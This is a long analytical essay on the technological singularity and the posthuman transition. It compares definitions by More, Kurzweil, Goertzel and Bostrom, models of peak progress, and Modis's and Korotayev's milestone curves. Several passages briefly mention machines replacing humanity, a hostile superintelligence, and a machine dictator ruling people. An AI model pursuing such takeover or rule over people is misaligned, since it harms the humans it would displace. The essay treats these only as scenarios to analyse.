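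An earlier version of this idea came up on the Extropians' list in May 1998, when Sandberg argued with another subscriber, Dan Clemmensen. Clemmensen expected a "spike", in which one person or a few people start a transition that takes days or weeks and ends with a single superintelligence. He described Sandberg's preferred scenario as a "swell", in which much of the research community, or even all of society, starts a transition that takes perhaps a decade and produces many superintelligences. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to become posthuman, because a spike would leave most people no time to take part.

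"Transhuman", the middle stage of More's surge, is hard to define. Bostrom (2003), in version 2.1 of the Transhumanist FAQ, traces the term to the futurist FM-2030, who used it as shorthand for "transitional human" and listed plastic surgery and frequent world travel among the signs. Bostrom saw no reason to think that frequent travellers are closer to posthumanity than anyone else. He also thought the concept too vague to settle whether modern medicine has already made us transhuman. Without an agreed test, nobody can show whether More was right to believe in 2002 that humanity was already at the near edge of the transhuman transition.

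He expected the posthuman singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess of around mid-century. He thought computers would probably match the brain's raw power by about 2030, but he was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow immediately. He also did not think the transition was inevitable, since a biological war might destroy humanity or a culture might turn against change. The earliest of his dates has passed and people still age, so nobody has yet completed the transition.

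### Why call a surge a singularity?

One of More's two reasons for using the word "singularity" at all was that the transition would be very short compared with the rest of history. If it began around 2002 and ended around 2050, it would occupy about 1 percent of the five thousand years since people began to write. More called the change fast "historically, if not subjectively". It would look like a vertical step on a chart of all history, but someone living through it would experience it over most of a working life, with perhaps a new treatment or a better implant every few years.

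His other reason is that posthuman life would be so different that present-day humans could understand little or none of it. This reason is weaker, because More also expected people to become posthuman in stages and to be at different stages at the same time. He thought it fairly likely, for example, that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence. Everyone would then have neighbours who were only slightly ahead and could explain what they were doing. Kurzweil replied that people would enhance themselves as technology advanced, so changes we could not understand today might be comprehensible when they occur. People of 2002 would still be unable to understand the lives of people of 2100, but the change from one to the other would be gradual.

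Max More also called the surge a "phase transition", a term from physics for changes such as the freezing of water. The closest model to this in Sandberg's 2010 review is the "metasystem transition", in which separate systems join into a larger one that controls them. Single cells did this when they formed multicellular organisms. The cells remained different from one another but came to depend on the whole. By analogy, some or all of humanity might become a superorganism. Its members need not be any cleverer or longer-lived than people today, so a posthuman society might contain no posthuman individuals. Sandberg pointed out that the model is mostly qualitative. Unless someone describes how the parts behave, it cannot be used to predict the transition's date or speed, or even to define it.

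### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil also tied the singularity to a change in people, which is why he dated it to 2045, sixteen years after human-level machines. He told More that the first computer to pass the Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it was human, would be a milestone but "will not immediately alter human identity" deeply enough to count. He expected the singularity only after biotechnology, nanotechnology, computing and brain science had matured together. In his 2005 book, which Transpolitica quotes, he described it as a period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", including the life cycle and death.

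Ray Kurzweil's calculations in 2002 implied that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. He therefore expected only a brief transhuman period, in which people and machines grow closer, followed by a posthuman period in which machine intelligence far exceeds that of unenhanced people.

Kurzweil disliked the word "posthuman", preferring "post biological", and objected when More wrote of "the remaining human future". He thought the new intelligence could properly be called human because it would come from human designs and from studying the human brain, and he hoped it would keep our better values. He also worried that talk of an end to the human future would make people feel they were losing something and turn them against the technology. That worry is a reason to choose the word carefully, but it doesn't affect what the new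 beings would be.

If a merged mind starts out half biological and half machine, and the machine half doubles in power every year, as Kurzweil said computing was doing in 2001, the biological part will supply about 0.1 percent of the total after ten years. From its composition alone, one could hardly distinguish such a mind from a machine that had never been a person. Kurzweil and More could agree on every fact about it and still use different words, because Kurzweil calls it human on the basis of its origin and values, while More calls it posthuman on the basis of its abilities.

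### Goertzel's transcension

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) distinguished the transition from its speed. He used "transcension", a word he borrowed from a novel by Damien Broderick and from the futurist John Smart, to mean a fundamental change that technology brings about in the nature of life and mind. A singularity is a transcension in which technology advances almost infinitely fast from a human point of view. Goertzel thought a singularity extremely likely, but he noted that a transcension could also happen if technology advanced at a constant rate, or even logarithmically, which means ever more slowly.

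Suppose transcension occurs when technology reaches ten times its present level, and that technology starts at 1 and is now rising by 0.1 units a year. Transcension then comes in 23 years if growth is exponential, 90 years if it is linear, and about 81,000 years if it follows the logarithmic curve X = 1 + ln(1 + 0.1t). The same transcension occurs in all three cases, but the logarithmic case certainly has no singularity. Goertzel remarked that nobody needs to fuss now about a transcension 10,000 years away, so speed still matters a great deal in practice.

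His definition also separates the transition from the arrival of superintelligence. He saw two strong options for humanity. One was to build an AI that improves itself without limit, guided by a principle that values happiness, growth and choice. The other, which he nicknamed "AI Big Brother", was to build a machine dictator that would keep the peace and prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology. Vinge's human era would be over under such a dictator, because a superior mind would exist, but people could go on living much as before, with the nature of human life unchanged.

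Goertzel did not say how large a change must be to count as fundamental. His precedent is the emergence of language, civilisation and rational thought among our proto-human ancestors. This indicates the scale he had in mind but not where the threshold lies, since writing and printing changed human experience too. He thought that after the singularity there might be many possible outcomes that depend on our choices, a single outcome that we reach whatever we do, or a realm that other minds already occupy. He had no idea how likely each was. Sandberg asks nearly the same question about metasystem transitions, which might lead to similar forms of organisation in similar circumstances or to quite different ones.

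Goertzel thought that Kurzweil played down how radical the change would be, and at times seemed to picture today's world "with funkier technology around". Kurzweil's insistence that the world after the singularity will still be human supports this reading, but is hard to reconcile with his forecast that machine intelligence will be trillions of times more powerful than biological intelligence by about 2050.

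### How to recognise a posthuman

A more exact definition comes from Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. A posthuman is "a being that has at least one posthuman capacity". A posthuman capacity is a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human being could attain without new technology. Bostrom lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body
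- cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as understanding music, humour or mathematics
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people

*Posthuman* (Greene, 2025), a reference article, calls this definition widely accepted. The definition's great advantage is that it always compares posthumans with people alive now, so they would still be posthuman after everyone else caught up. The meaning of "greatly" is still open to argument. Because one capacity is enough, someone who stayed healthy for 300 years with an ordinary mind would qualify. If More was right that long life will come before superintelligence, the first posthumans may be people of this kind, who would look no different from other people until they were about eighty.

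Bostrom describes how you might become posthuman. At first your skin looks younger, a bad knee heals, and you find it easier to concentrate. You watch less television and take up the saxophone. So far, all your capacities are within the normal human range. By your 170th birthday you have invented new art forms, and you and your friends speak a language that grew out of English but can express thoughts no unenhanced person could have. There is no particular day in the story on which you become posthuman. The transition happens to one person and doesn't require the rest of the world to change quickly.

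Bostrom has also described a posthuman condition for a whole civilisation, defined as meeting at least one of six criteria. The right-hand column shows what each would involve.

| Criterion | What it would take |
|---|---|
| More than 1 trillion people | About 120 times today's population, which would take some 480 years at 1 percent growth a year |
| Life expectancy above 500 years | A risk of death below 0.2 percent a year, if the risk is the same at every age |
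| A large fraction of people with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum | An IQ of roughly 225, if intelligence follows a bell curve and the maximum belongs to the cleverest of 8 billion people |
| Near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time | Perhaps life in virtual reality, with no improvement in anyone's abilities |
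| Psychological suffering becomes rare | Perhaps safe control of the brain circuits behind well-being, though Bostrom sets no figure |
| Any other change of comparable size or depth | A matter of judgement |

The numbers make the list look more precise than it is. No intelligence test can measure an IQ of 225, because there is nobody to calibrate it on, and the last criterion is broad enough to include almost any dramatic change. Bostrom conceded that the definition is vague and arbitrary. The lifespan criterion is the clearest. He estimated that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average, so stopping the effects of ageing would be enough to meet it, even without superintelligence. Demographers would still have to assume for centuries that the death rate stayed low at ages nobody had yet reached.

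A civilisation could also reach the same population threshold through five centuries of ordinary growth or as suddenly as in Clemmensen's spike. Bostrom's 2003 FAQ observes that uploads could reproduce extremely quickly by copying themselves. If a single upload and all its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than a trillion after 40 days, given enough computers to run them.

The posthuman condition does not require any posthuman beings. A trillion people with today's bodies and minds, spread across the solar system, would meet the first criterion. Bostrom meant the list to describe a level of technology or wealth at which human life is radically different, whatever the cause. His definition of a posthuman being is stricter. In the 2003 FAQ, he wrote that becoming posthuman would take radical changes to our brains and bodies, and he rejected the idea that we could do it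 by thinking of ourselves differently. The Transhuman Page's "posthumanity" could refer to either the beings or the condition.

Bostrom uses "singularity" only for an abrupt rise into the posthuman condition, and treats a gradual rise as equally coherent. Many people who look forward to posthumanity expect a gradual rise. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) reported that some transhumanists expected a singularity, while others thought it more likely that progress in AI would never bring any very sudden change. The second group expects a posthuman transition without a singularity, so for them "singularity" cannot mean the transition itself.

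### Machines with no human past

Transhumanists have disagreed about whether posthumans could include machines built from scratch, which, unlike uploads or the 170-year-old in Bostrom's story, were never human. The Extropians' FAQ excludes such machines, since it describes posthumans as evolving from present-day humans. A 1998 draft of the Transhumanist FAQ is ambiguous. It defines a posthuman as "a human successor that has been transformed and augmented", but adds that posthumans could be completely synthetic. Both statements can be true if a person's body is replaced part by part until nothing biological is left, and the draft does mention a gradual replacement of human bodies. By 2003 Bostrom had removed the ambiguity by writing that posthumans "could be completely synthetic artificial intelligences".

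Bostrom's 2008 definition also includes machines, because it applies to any "being" with the right capacities. The abstract of a 2013 reprint, *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, says "a human being" instead, which would exclude machines, but the essay itself is better evidence of what Bostrom meant. However, the essay's main argument, that it could be very good for us to become posthuman, applies only to beings with a human past, because a machine's having a wonderful life would not itself improve the life of any existing person.

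More's position differs between his texts. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats a definition from 1990 in which intelligent life evolves beyond its currently human form, and machines could be the next form. In 2002, however, More put machines that leave humans behind under his second definition and reserved the surge for people who change. Kurzweil's test is easier to pass. If intelligence is human because it derives from human designs, every machine that people build passes, including one that is hostile to them. His definition could exclude a hostile machine only by requiring human values, which he presented only as something to strive for.

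Outside observers have often assumed that the successors will be machines. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, transhumanists expect a technologically enhanced "computational form" to emerge and go beyond the human. This description covers uploads and artificial intelligences but leaves out the long-lived biological people whom More expected first. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, and leaves open who will run that civilisation afterwards.

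The disagreement would matter most if machines with no human past replaced humanity completely.

| Source | Are such machines posthuman? | What their replacing humanity would be |
|---|---|---|
| Transhuman Page | Probably not, since it is humanity that "will become" posthumanity | Probably not the usual singularity |
| Extropy Institute's FAQ | No | The end of humanity, with no posthumans |
| Sandberg, 2010 | No, he lists artificial intelligences separately | A phase transition, and so a singularity |
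| More, 2002 | Not in the surge | The AI takeover of his second definition |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | He would call them human if they kept human values | Still a human future, on the same condition |
| Goertzel, 2004 | He sets no requirement of human ancestry | A transcension, if life and mind changed fundamentally |
| Bostrom, 2003 and 2008 | Yes, if their capacities are great enough | A world of posthumans |

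Bostrom added in 2003 that the word "posthuman" does not imply that humans no longer exist, and he counted a superintelligence hostile to people among the gravest threats to our existence. But his definition does not rule out a posthuman world from which humans have disappeared. A forecast of posthumanity by 2050 could therefore come true because people had been transformed or because they had died out, so readers need to know the forecaster's definition to judge whether to welcome it.

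## Whether peak progress and the posthuman transition can come apart

The peak of progress and the posthuman transition are not linked by definition, so anyone who treats them as a single event must think that something in the world connects them. That connection is usually taken to be intelligence, because more intelligent minds might both speed up progress and be posthuman. Four imagined histories show how far this connection holds.

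### A peak without posthumans

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring a singularity. Without it, Vinge expected tools and design problems to become so complex that "progress as a whole would level off". He called this future Gunther Stent's golden age, after a book by Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley. Progress would peak in this future, so it would include a singularity as the FAQ defines the term, but not as Vinge does.

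Bostrom and Vinge agreed on less than it seems. Bostrom did not predict that progress would level off. He thought nanotechnology would fairly soon lead to superintelligence, because it would make powerful hardware cheap and might make uploading possible. He thought the period without superintelligence would probably be short, while Vinge thought it could last for the rest of history.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a scenario in which programmers never learn to write software that makes full use of better hardware. Large automation projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for faster chips falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends although no physical barrier is in sight. In 2040, ageing enthusiasts are still waiting for the singularity. If humanity then avoids nuclear war, the population declines peacefully and everyone enjoys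 a high standard of living.

Vinge had suggested a formula for this failure in 1998, without claiming that it was true. In "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that power doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the formula alone produces steady improvement in software rather than a peak. Progress ends only if disappointed customers stop paying for better hardware, a step Vinge added in 2007. The early part of his history already looks doubtful, since AI was helping researchers build better AI by 2025, but the same kind of failure could still happen at a higher level of technology.

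Vinge's golden age would eventually include posthumans too. He recommended research into longer life and imagined individuals still alive in 500 years. By Bostrom's definition, anyone in good health at that age is posthuman. Vinge also thought the species would "become something greater" within perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years, even without a singularity. A peak with no posthumans at all would require people to refuse such changes forever or die out before making them.

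The biophysicist John Platt had described the same order of events four decades earlier, with progress peaking in the twentieth century and posthumans arriving long afterwards. In *The Step to Man* (1965), he suggested that humanity was living through the fastest change in its whole evolution, "either past or to come". Travel, communication, weapons and research spending were all nearing limits. A steady society might follow and last for a thousand or a million years, giving people time to reshape the human organism.

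Computers were the weak point in Platt's case. He reported that their designers expected a further improvement of 10 or 100 times. But by Kurzweil's figures, the computing power that a fixed sum could buy rose more than a thousandfold over the next twenty years.

### Posthumans without a peak

Suppose that from 2100 technology advances by the same amount every year, and that doctors use it to lengthen healthy life by one month a year. If people stay healthy until 80 at the start, they will stay healthy until 200 by 3540. The average person will then be posthuman in Bostrom's sense, even though progress was never faster in one year than in another.

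Posthumans could also appear while progress is accelerating and then make it accelerate further. Kurzweil, for example, expects people to merge with machines long before technology nears its physical limits. The inflection point would then come after posthumans appear, and there might be no unenhanced people left by that time.

If technology has a ceiling, progress would eventually slow in both histories, though in the steady one it would first continue at the same rate for a long time. Posthumans could exist without progress ever slowing only if progress had no limit. Even with a ceiling, peak progress and the posthuman transition can be centuries apart.

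### Machines reach the peak and people stay the same

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might do so much research that a century of technological progress takes a decade. An "industrial explosion" follows, in which industry expands faster and faster. Suppose this acceleration ends in 2060, when machines begin to run out of useful things to discover and build. Progress would then have peaked, but people might still have the same bodies and minds as their grandparents.

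It is hard to explain why people would still be human after progress peaked, since machines close to the limits of possible technology would presumably know how to slow ageing enough to make people posthuman. People would remain human only if they refused the treatment, could not get it, or lived under a ruler who banned it, like Goertzel's machine dictator.

This case is quite plausible as a temporary state, however. To prove that a treatment adds fifty healthy years, doctors may have to wait decades for their patients to grow old, unless they find a reliable early sign that it works. Progress driven by machines could peak during that wait. But if sufficiently capable machines count as posthuman, as they do for Bostrom, both the peak and the posthuman transition would have happened.

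Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concluded that "singularity" stands for two very different scenarios. In one, superintelligent machines emerge, which writers usually treat as a threat. In the other, humans amplify their intelligence and become superintelligent posthumans, which writers usually treat as a triumph. Eden blamed this ambiguity for "endless confusion" and gave examples from the Guardian and Ars Technica. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski had noticed the same ambiguity in a 2013 review of an essay collection Eden co-edited.

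The distinction is useful but doesn't cover every case here. Eden requires both scenarios to include acceleration and a discontinuity, so he would exclude a posthuman transition that took 1,440 years, or a golden age in which progress faded away. Linking disaster to machines is also too simple, because Eden warned that a superintelligence, whether artificial or posthuman, might be lethally indifferent to ordinary people. He saw the two scenarios as competitors in a race, and quoted the philosopher David Pearce's question about its outcome, "Will our successors be our descendants?"

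### Both together

Amplifying human intelligence, Vinge's favourite alternative to AI, leads most directly to peak progress and the posthuman transition happening together. Vinge thought in 1993 that it would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks in any written intelligence test. Suppose that the link between such people and their machines becomes so close that they do research ten times as fast, and that much of this research goes into improving the link. Within a few decades most people are using it, and they quickly make the remaining discoveries.

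The logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how soon the peak would follow the arrival of posthumans. With r = 0.1 and a ceiling a million times higher than the level of technology when they arrive, the inflection point comes 138 years later. If posthumans raise r to 1, it comes after 14 years. If the ceiling is only ten times higher, it comes after 22 years with r = 0.1 and about two years with r = 1.

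Posthumans could therefore bring a distant peak in progress close to their own arrival, which is the best reason for treating the two events as one. But superintelligent machines would bring the peak forward just as much if they raised r by the same amount. A peak that came this soon might also precede the end of the transition. If enhancement took thirty years to spread through the population, progress could already be slowing when most people became posthuman.

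### Are human minds the bottleneck?

The strongest argument for linking the two events is that progress might level off because the remaining problems are too hard for human brains. In that case, better minds would restart it, so the true peak could not come until such minds existed.

Stent's golden age gives this argument some support. According to Delbruck's review of his book, Stent thought that mathematics had no end but doubted that evolution had equipped the human brain for future mathematical problems. Vinge pointed out that Stent had said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast. Vinge also liked to quote "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially, and he blamed this on human minds failing to keep up. In the 1998 discussion, Chislenko warned that faster hardware alone would not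 help. He said that if engineers could model the intelligence of an insect, a million times more computing power would give them only "a lot of very fast insects".

Suppose that human minds can take technology only to level 100. With r = 0.1, progress peaks at 2.5 units a year and then fades. If better minds appear centuries later and raise the ceiling to 10,000, progress peaks again at 250 units a year, and the first peak was not the time of fastest progress. If better minds never appear, the first peak remains the fastest. The argument therefore proves only that nobody can be sure a peak is final while such minds remain possible, not that progress cannot peak without them.

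The better minds do not have to be posthuman either. In the 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI published in October 2026, a machine had done work that Stent thought might be beyond human brains, but the mathematicians who read the papers had not themselves changed.

Other limits would remain however intelligent the minds were. Platt noted that a traveller moving at around 17,000 miles an hour is in orbit rather than flying, and that signals cannot travel faster than light. Travel and communication on Earth can therefore reach a final plateau with human minds alone. In his physics example, the limit was money. The energy of the largest particle accelerators had risen tenfold every seven years for 35 years, but one proposed machine would have taken a large part of the world's spending on physics. Better minds might design a cheaper accelerator, so intelligence can ease this limit without removing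 it.

Experiments are the most important test, because research needs them as well as thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five possible bottlenecks in AI research: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training models and for running models. Better minds would directly relieve only the shortage of labour.

How much they help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let C be the amount of thinking and P the amount of everything else that research needs, such as equipment. A standard formula for total research effort is

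R = [0.7C^ρ + 0.3P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The weight of 0.7 comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which uses US data showing that labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. The paper assumes σ = 1, which makes the formula C^0.7 × P^0.3. The table starts with C and P both at 1 and increases only C. The last column assumes that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to research.

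| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the thinking | Effort with 1,000,000 times the thinking | Share of the budget spent on thinking, after the 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 503 | 490,000 | 99% |
| 1 | 126 | 15,800 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the top two rows, human minds were the bottleneck, so better minds make research much faster. In the bottom two, a million geniuses are hardly more useful than a thousand because they all have to wait for laboratories.

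Nobody knows which row describes AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ between thinking and computing power with two models. In the basic model, the two could easily replace each other. The other model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, and its estimate of σ was close to 0. The data on computing and wages were also limited. So the argument that progress cannot peak before better minds exist is strong under one model and weak under the other.

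Delays limit rapid progress less than shortages do. Max More objected in 1998 that even very fast minds would have to run experiments and wait for the results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies, in effect, that a fixed delay of a few years between research and results would postpone rapid progress but not prevent it.

Unenhanced people could also remain a bottleneck long after machines became better than them at most things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which every 1 percent improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do by μ percent. If μ is 0.5 and people start with half the tasks, AI must become 2,500 times better before their share falls to 1 percent. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop the improvement before then.

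### Who would take part

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Gregory Benford said that "most of humanity won't take part". He argued that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or supplies would interrupt anyone who tried to leave the rest of humanity behind. A small group's thinking might move beyond our view, but the group would still need physical goods and protection from "outraged humanity".

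The mathematical part of this is true only for some kinds of resistance. The hyperbolic curve X′ = 0.02X², starting from X = 1, becomes infinite in year 50. Subtracting a resistance of 0.01X halves the initial growth rate, but X still becomes infinite in year 69. Resistance removes the infinity only if it grows faster than the growth term. For example, subtracting 0.0002X³ makes the curve level off at 100. In that case, Benford's resistance turns the mathematical singularity into the inflection point described in the FAQ.

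How many people would take part in a posthuman transition depends partly on how quickly enhancements spread. Sandberg observed in the same discussion that Swedes still called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", because in the 1980s hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable part of the population did. But if new enhancements appeared faster than old ones spread, the gap between the first users and everyone else would widen.

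Unlike Benford, Vinge thought the new beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not particularly need those who stayed behind. Their dependence on others affects whether there is a posthuman transition at all. A few thousand posthumans who rely on everyone else for electricity are neither common nor dominant, so the world would not have become posthuman. If they controlled their own factories and outcompeted everyone else, the world might have become posthuman even though most people had not changed.

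The question of who counts came up again on the Extropians' list in September 2001, after the philosopher Mark Walker asked whether beings much wiser than us would be justified in ruling us by force and deceit, as Plato thought philosopher-kings would be. Charles Hixson (2001), in *Re: Questions about the Singularity*, rejected the idea that wisdom gives anyone such a right. He added that when post-singularity beings appear, "everyone will be post singularity", if the singularity happens at a particular time.

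Walker replied the same day that in Hixson's sense even vermin and lice will be post-singularity. He assumed only that some beings would have enhanced intelligence, since others might refuse enhancement for religious or ethical reasons. Hixson used "post-singularity" for a date, and Walker used it for a kind of being. Both were right in their own terms, but only Walker's meaning allows anyone to ask how the enhanced should treat the unenhanced. The peak of progress is like Hixson's date in that everyone alive afterwards is past it, but some of them may not become posthuman.

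### What an observer would measure

To detect the peak, an observer has to choose a measure of technology and record how much it rises each year. On a logistic curve with r = 0.1, progress is 0.25 percent slower one year after the peak than at the peak, 6 percent slower after five years, and 21 percent slower after ten. With imperfect data, people would probably need about a decade to notice the slowdown. If r is 1, progress slows by 21 percent in one year.

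Observers could still be measuring the wrong thing. Dickerson imagined a Neolithic farm adviser who defined progress as mastery over new species of plants and animals. After the early successes with grasses, beans, sheep and cattle, the adviser would have reported that progress had stopped, even though writing, metalworking and cities were still to come. An observer should therefore follow several measures, and keep looking for new ones after the old ones have levelled off.

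The observer could look at research budgets to find out whether a shortage of minds caused the slowdown. If thinking becomes cheap and abundant while its share of spending collapses, as in the lower rows of the table, then experiments or equipment are limiting progress. Better minds would do little to restore its old speed.

Identifying posthumans requires a different kind of evidence, which comes from examining individuals. An afternoon of tests against the best unenhanced people might be enough to reveal an enhanced memory or a new talent for mathematics. Long life would take much longer to establish. Nobody alive today is over 120, so nobody can turn 150 before 2056, although a 90-year-old with the heart and muscles of a 25-year-old would be strong evidence before then. We would need a census to learn how common posthumans were, and records of property and political office to learn whether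 they were dominant.

Superintelligent machines would leave other traces. In 1998 Vinge suggested watching for lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between industries, and for leading research groups that are no longer short of scientists and engineers. If these signs appeared while medical examinations found only ordinary people, machines would be driving progress without a posthuman transition. A close partnership between people and machines would be the hardest case to classify, because if the work stopped whenever either was removed, no one could say which was responsible for the discoveries.

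## Whether progress is near its peak

World population is a good place to look for a peak, because it drives the FAQ's feedback loop and its fastest growth is already in the past. It has also been used to predict an exact date for a singularity. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday* in *Science*, which calculated that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

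### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. This assumption leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that humans are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. They let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

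N′ = aN^(1 + 1/k),

where a and k are constants. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958, and found

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7 percent. The three researchers remarked that Charlemagne could have used such a formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

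The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Rocha (2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*) stresses that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Von Foerster's article went on to discuss how people might control their numbers.

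The table compares the formula with the record in Our World in Data's *Population Growth*.

| Year | Formula, billions | Record, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |

The formula's population estimate was about 10 percent too low for 1975 and more than three times too high for 2020. Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs interviewed, said that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still larger than the formula predicted.

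Yet growth had stopped following the formula about twenty years earlier. In 1963 the formula predicted growth of 1.5 percent a year, and actual growth was 2.2 percent. By 1987 it predicted 2.5 percent, and actual growth had fallen to about 1.8 percent. The population stayed close to the curve into the 1990s only because earlier growth had put it ahead. The change was therefore visible in the total a generation later than in the growth rate.

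When world population grew fastest depends on whether growth is measured as a percentage or as the number of people added each year. The percentage growth rate peaked in 1962 and 1963, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). The yearly increase peaked about 25 years later, in the late 1980s, at nearly 90 million people. It kept rising after the percentage had begun to fall because the percentage applied to more people: 2.2 percent of 3.2 billion is 70 million, while 1.75 percent of 5.1 billion is 89 million.

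By the FAQ's standard, world population reached its inflection point in the late 1980s, when yearly additions peaked. The UN expects the total to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084. If that is right, the population at the inflection point was about half its eventual maximum, as it would be on a logistic curve.

In 1960, von Foerster and his coauthors calculated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate, and they mentioned laws and heavy taxes on large families as possible means. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then. It fell mostly for the social reasons Sandberg gave in 1998.

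### Counting the milestones of history

Population is only one input to progress. A few researchers have tried to measure the speed of all change since the Big Bang, using the time between great events. The best-known attempt is by the physicist Theodore Modis, whom Sandberg lists among those who define the singularity as an inflection point. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains how he collected 15 timelines of important events, with 302 entries in all. He treated each cluster of entries around a date as one milestone, which gave him 28 milestones. The last three are modern physics, cars and aeroplanes (dated 1900); DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (1950); and the Internet and the human genome (1995).

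Modis calculated the speed of change from the dates of milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all milestones are equally important. The change is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows the milestone, so his "amount of change" is effectively the number of milestones per year. The gap following the Industrial Revolution was 123 years, the gap following the 1900 milestone was 50 years, and the gap following the 1950 milestone was 45 years.

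Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to these figures. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. The curve is exponential when plotted against the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time, because gaps that shrink by a fixed factor add up to a finite total. This curve implied milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, a new one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. On the logistic curve, change was fastest in the mid-1990s and the next milestones come in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

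Eight years later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) compared these forecasts with what had happened. He now gave 2008, 2015 and 2018 as the years in which the exponential trend implied milestones, and observed that none had appeared in those years. He still expected the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and concluded that the concept of a singularity was unnecessary.

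The missing milestones are good evidence against that particular exponential, but much weaker evidence for a peak in the 1990s, which depends on the date of a single milestone, the next one. If it comes in 2033, the gap since 1995 will be 38 years. But historians might date it to 2022, when the release of ChatGPT brought AI to the general public. The gap would then be 27 years, the shortest on the list, and change would still have been accelerating by Modis's measure.

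### Korotayev's curve and Panov's list

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used in a chart. Andrey Korotayev, who works on long-term historical trends in Moscow, found that the number of milestones per year, y, closely follows

y = 2.054/(2029 − t).

The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.999). Kurzweil had described the acceleration in his chart as exponential, but this curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029.

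Korotayev then repeated the analysis with the Russian physicist Alexander Panov's list of 20 "biospheric revolutions," which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov and Modis worked independently and shared no sources. Their lists bear little resemblance to each other over long stretches, such as the 400 million years after the first land animals. Yet Panov's list gave almost the same curve, which reaches infinity in 2027 and has an R² of 0.9991. Von Foerster's date also rounds to 2027.

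Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list implies four or five milestones between 2000 and 2026, and by now a new one every year and a half, each as important as the Industrial Revolution. Korotayev instead reads 2027 and 2029 as signs of an inflection point, after which global development will slow down, and he believes that the slowdown began some decades ago. His reason is that population was following the same kind of curve towards the same date when it departed from it in the early 1970s. Others who have analysed such lists date the turn differently. Panov's own method gave 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko's gave 1981.

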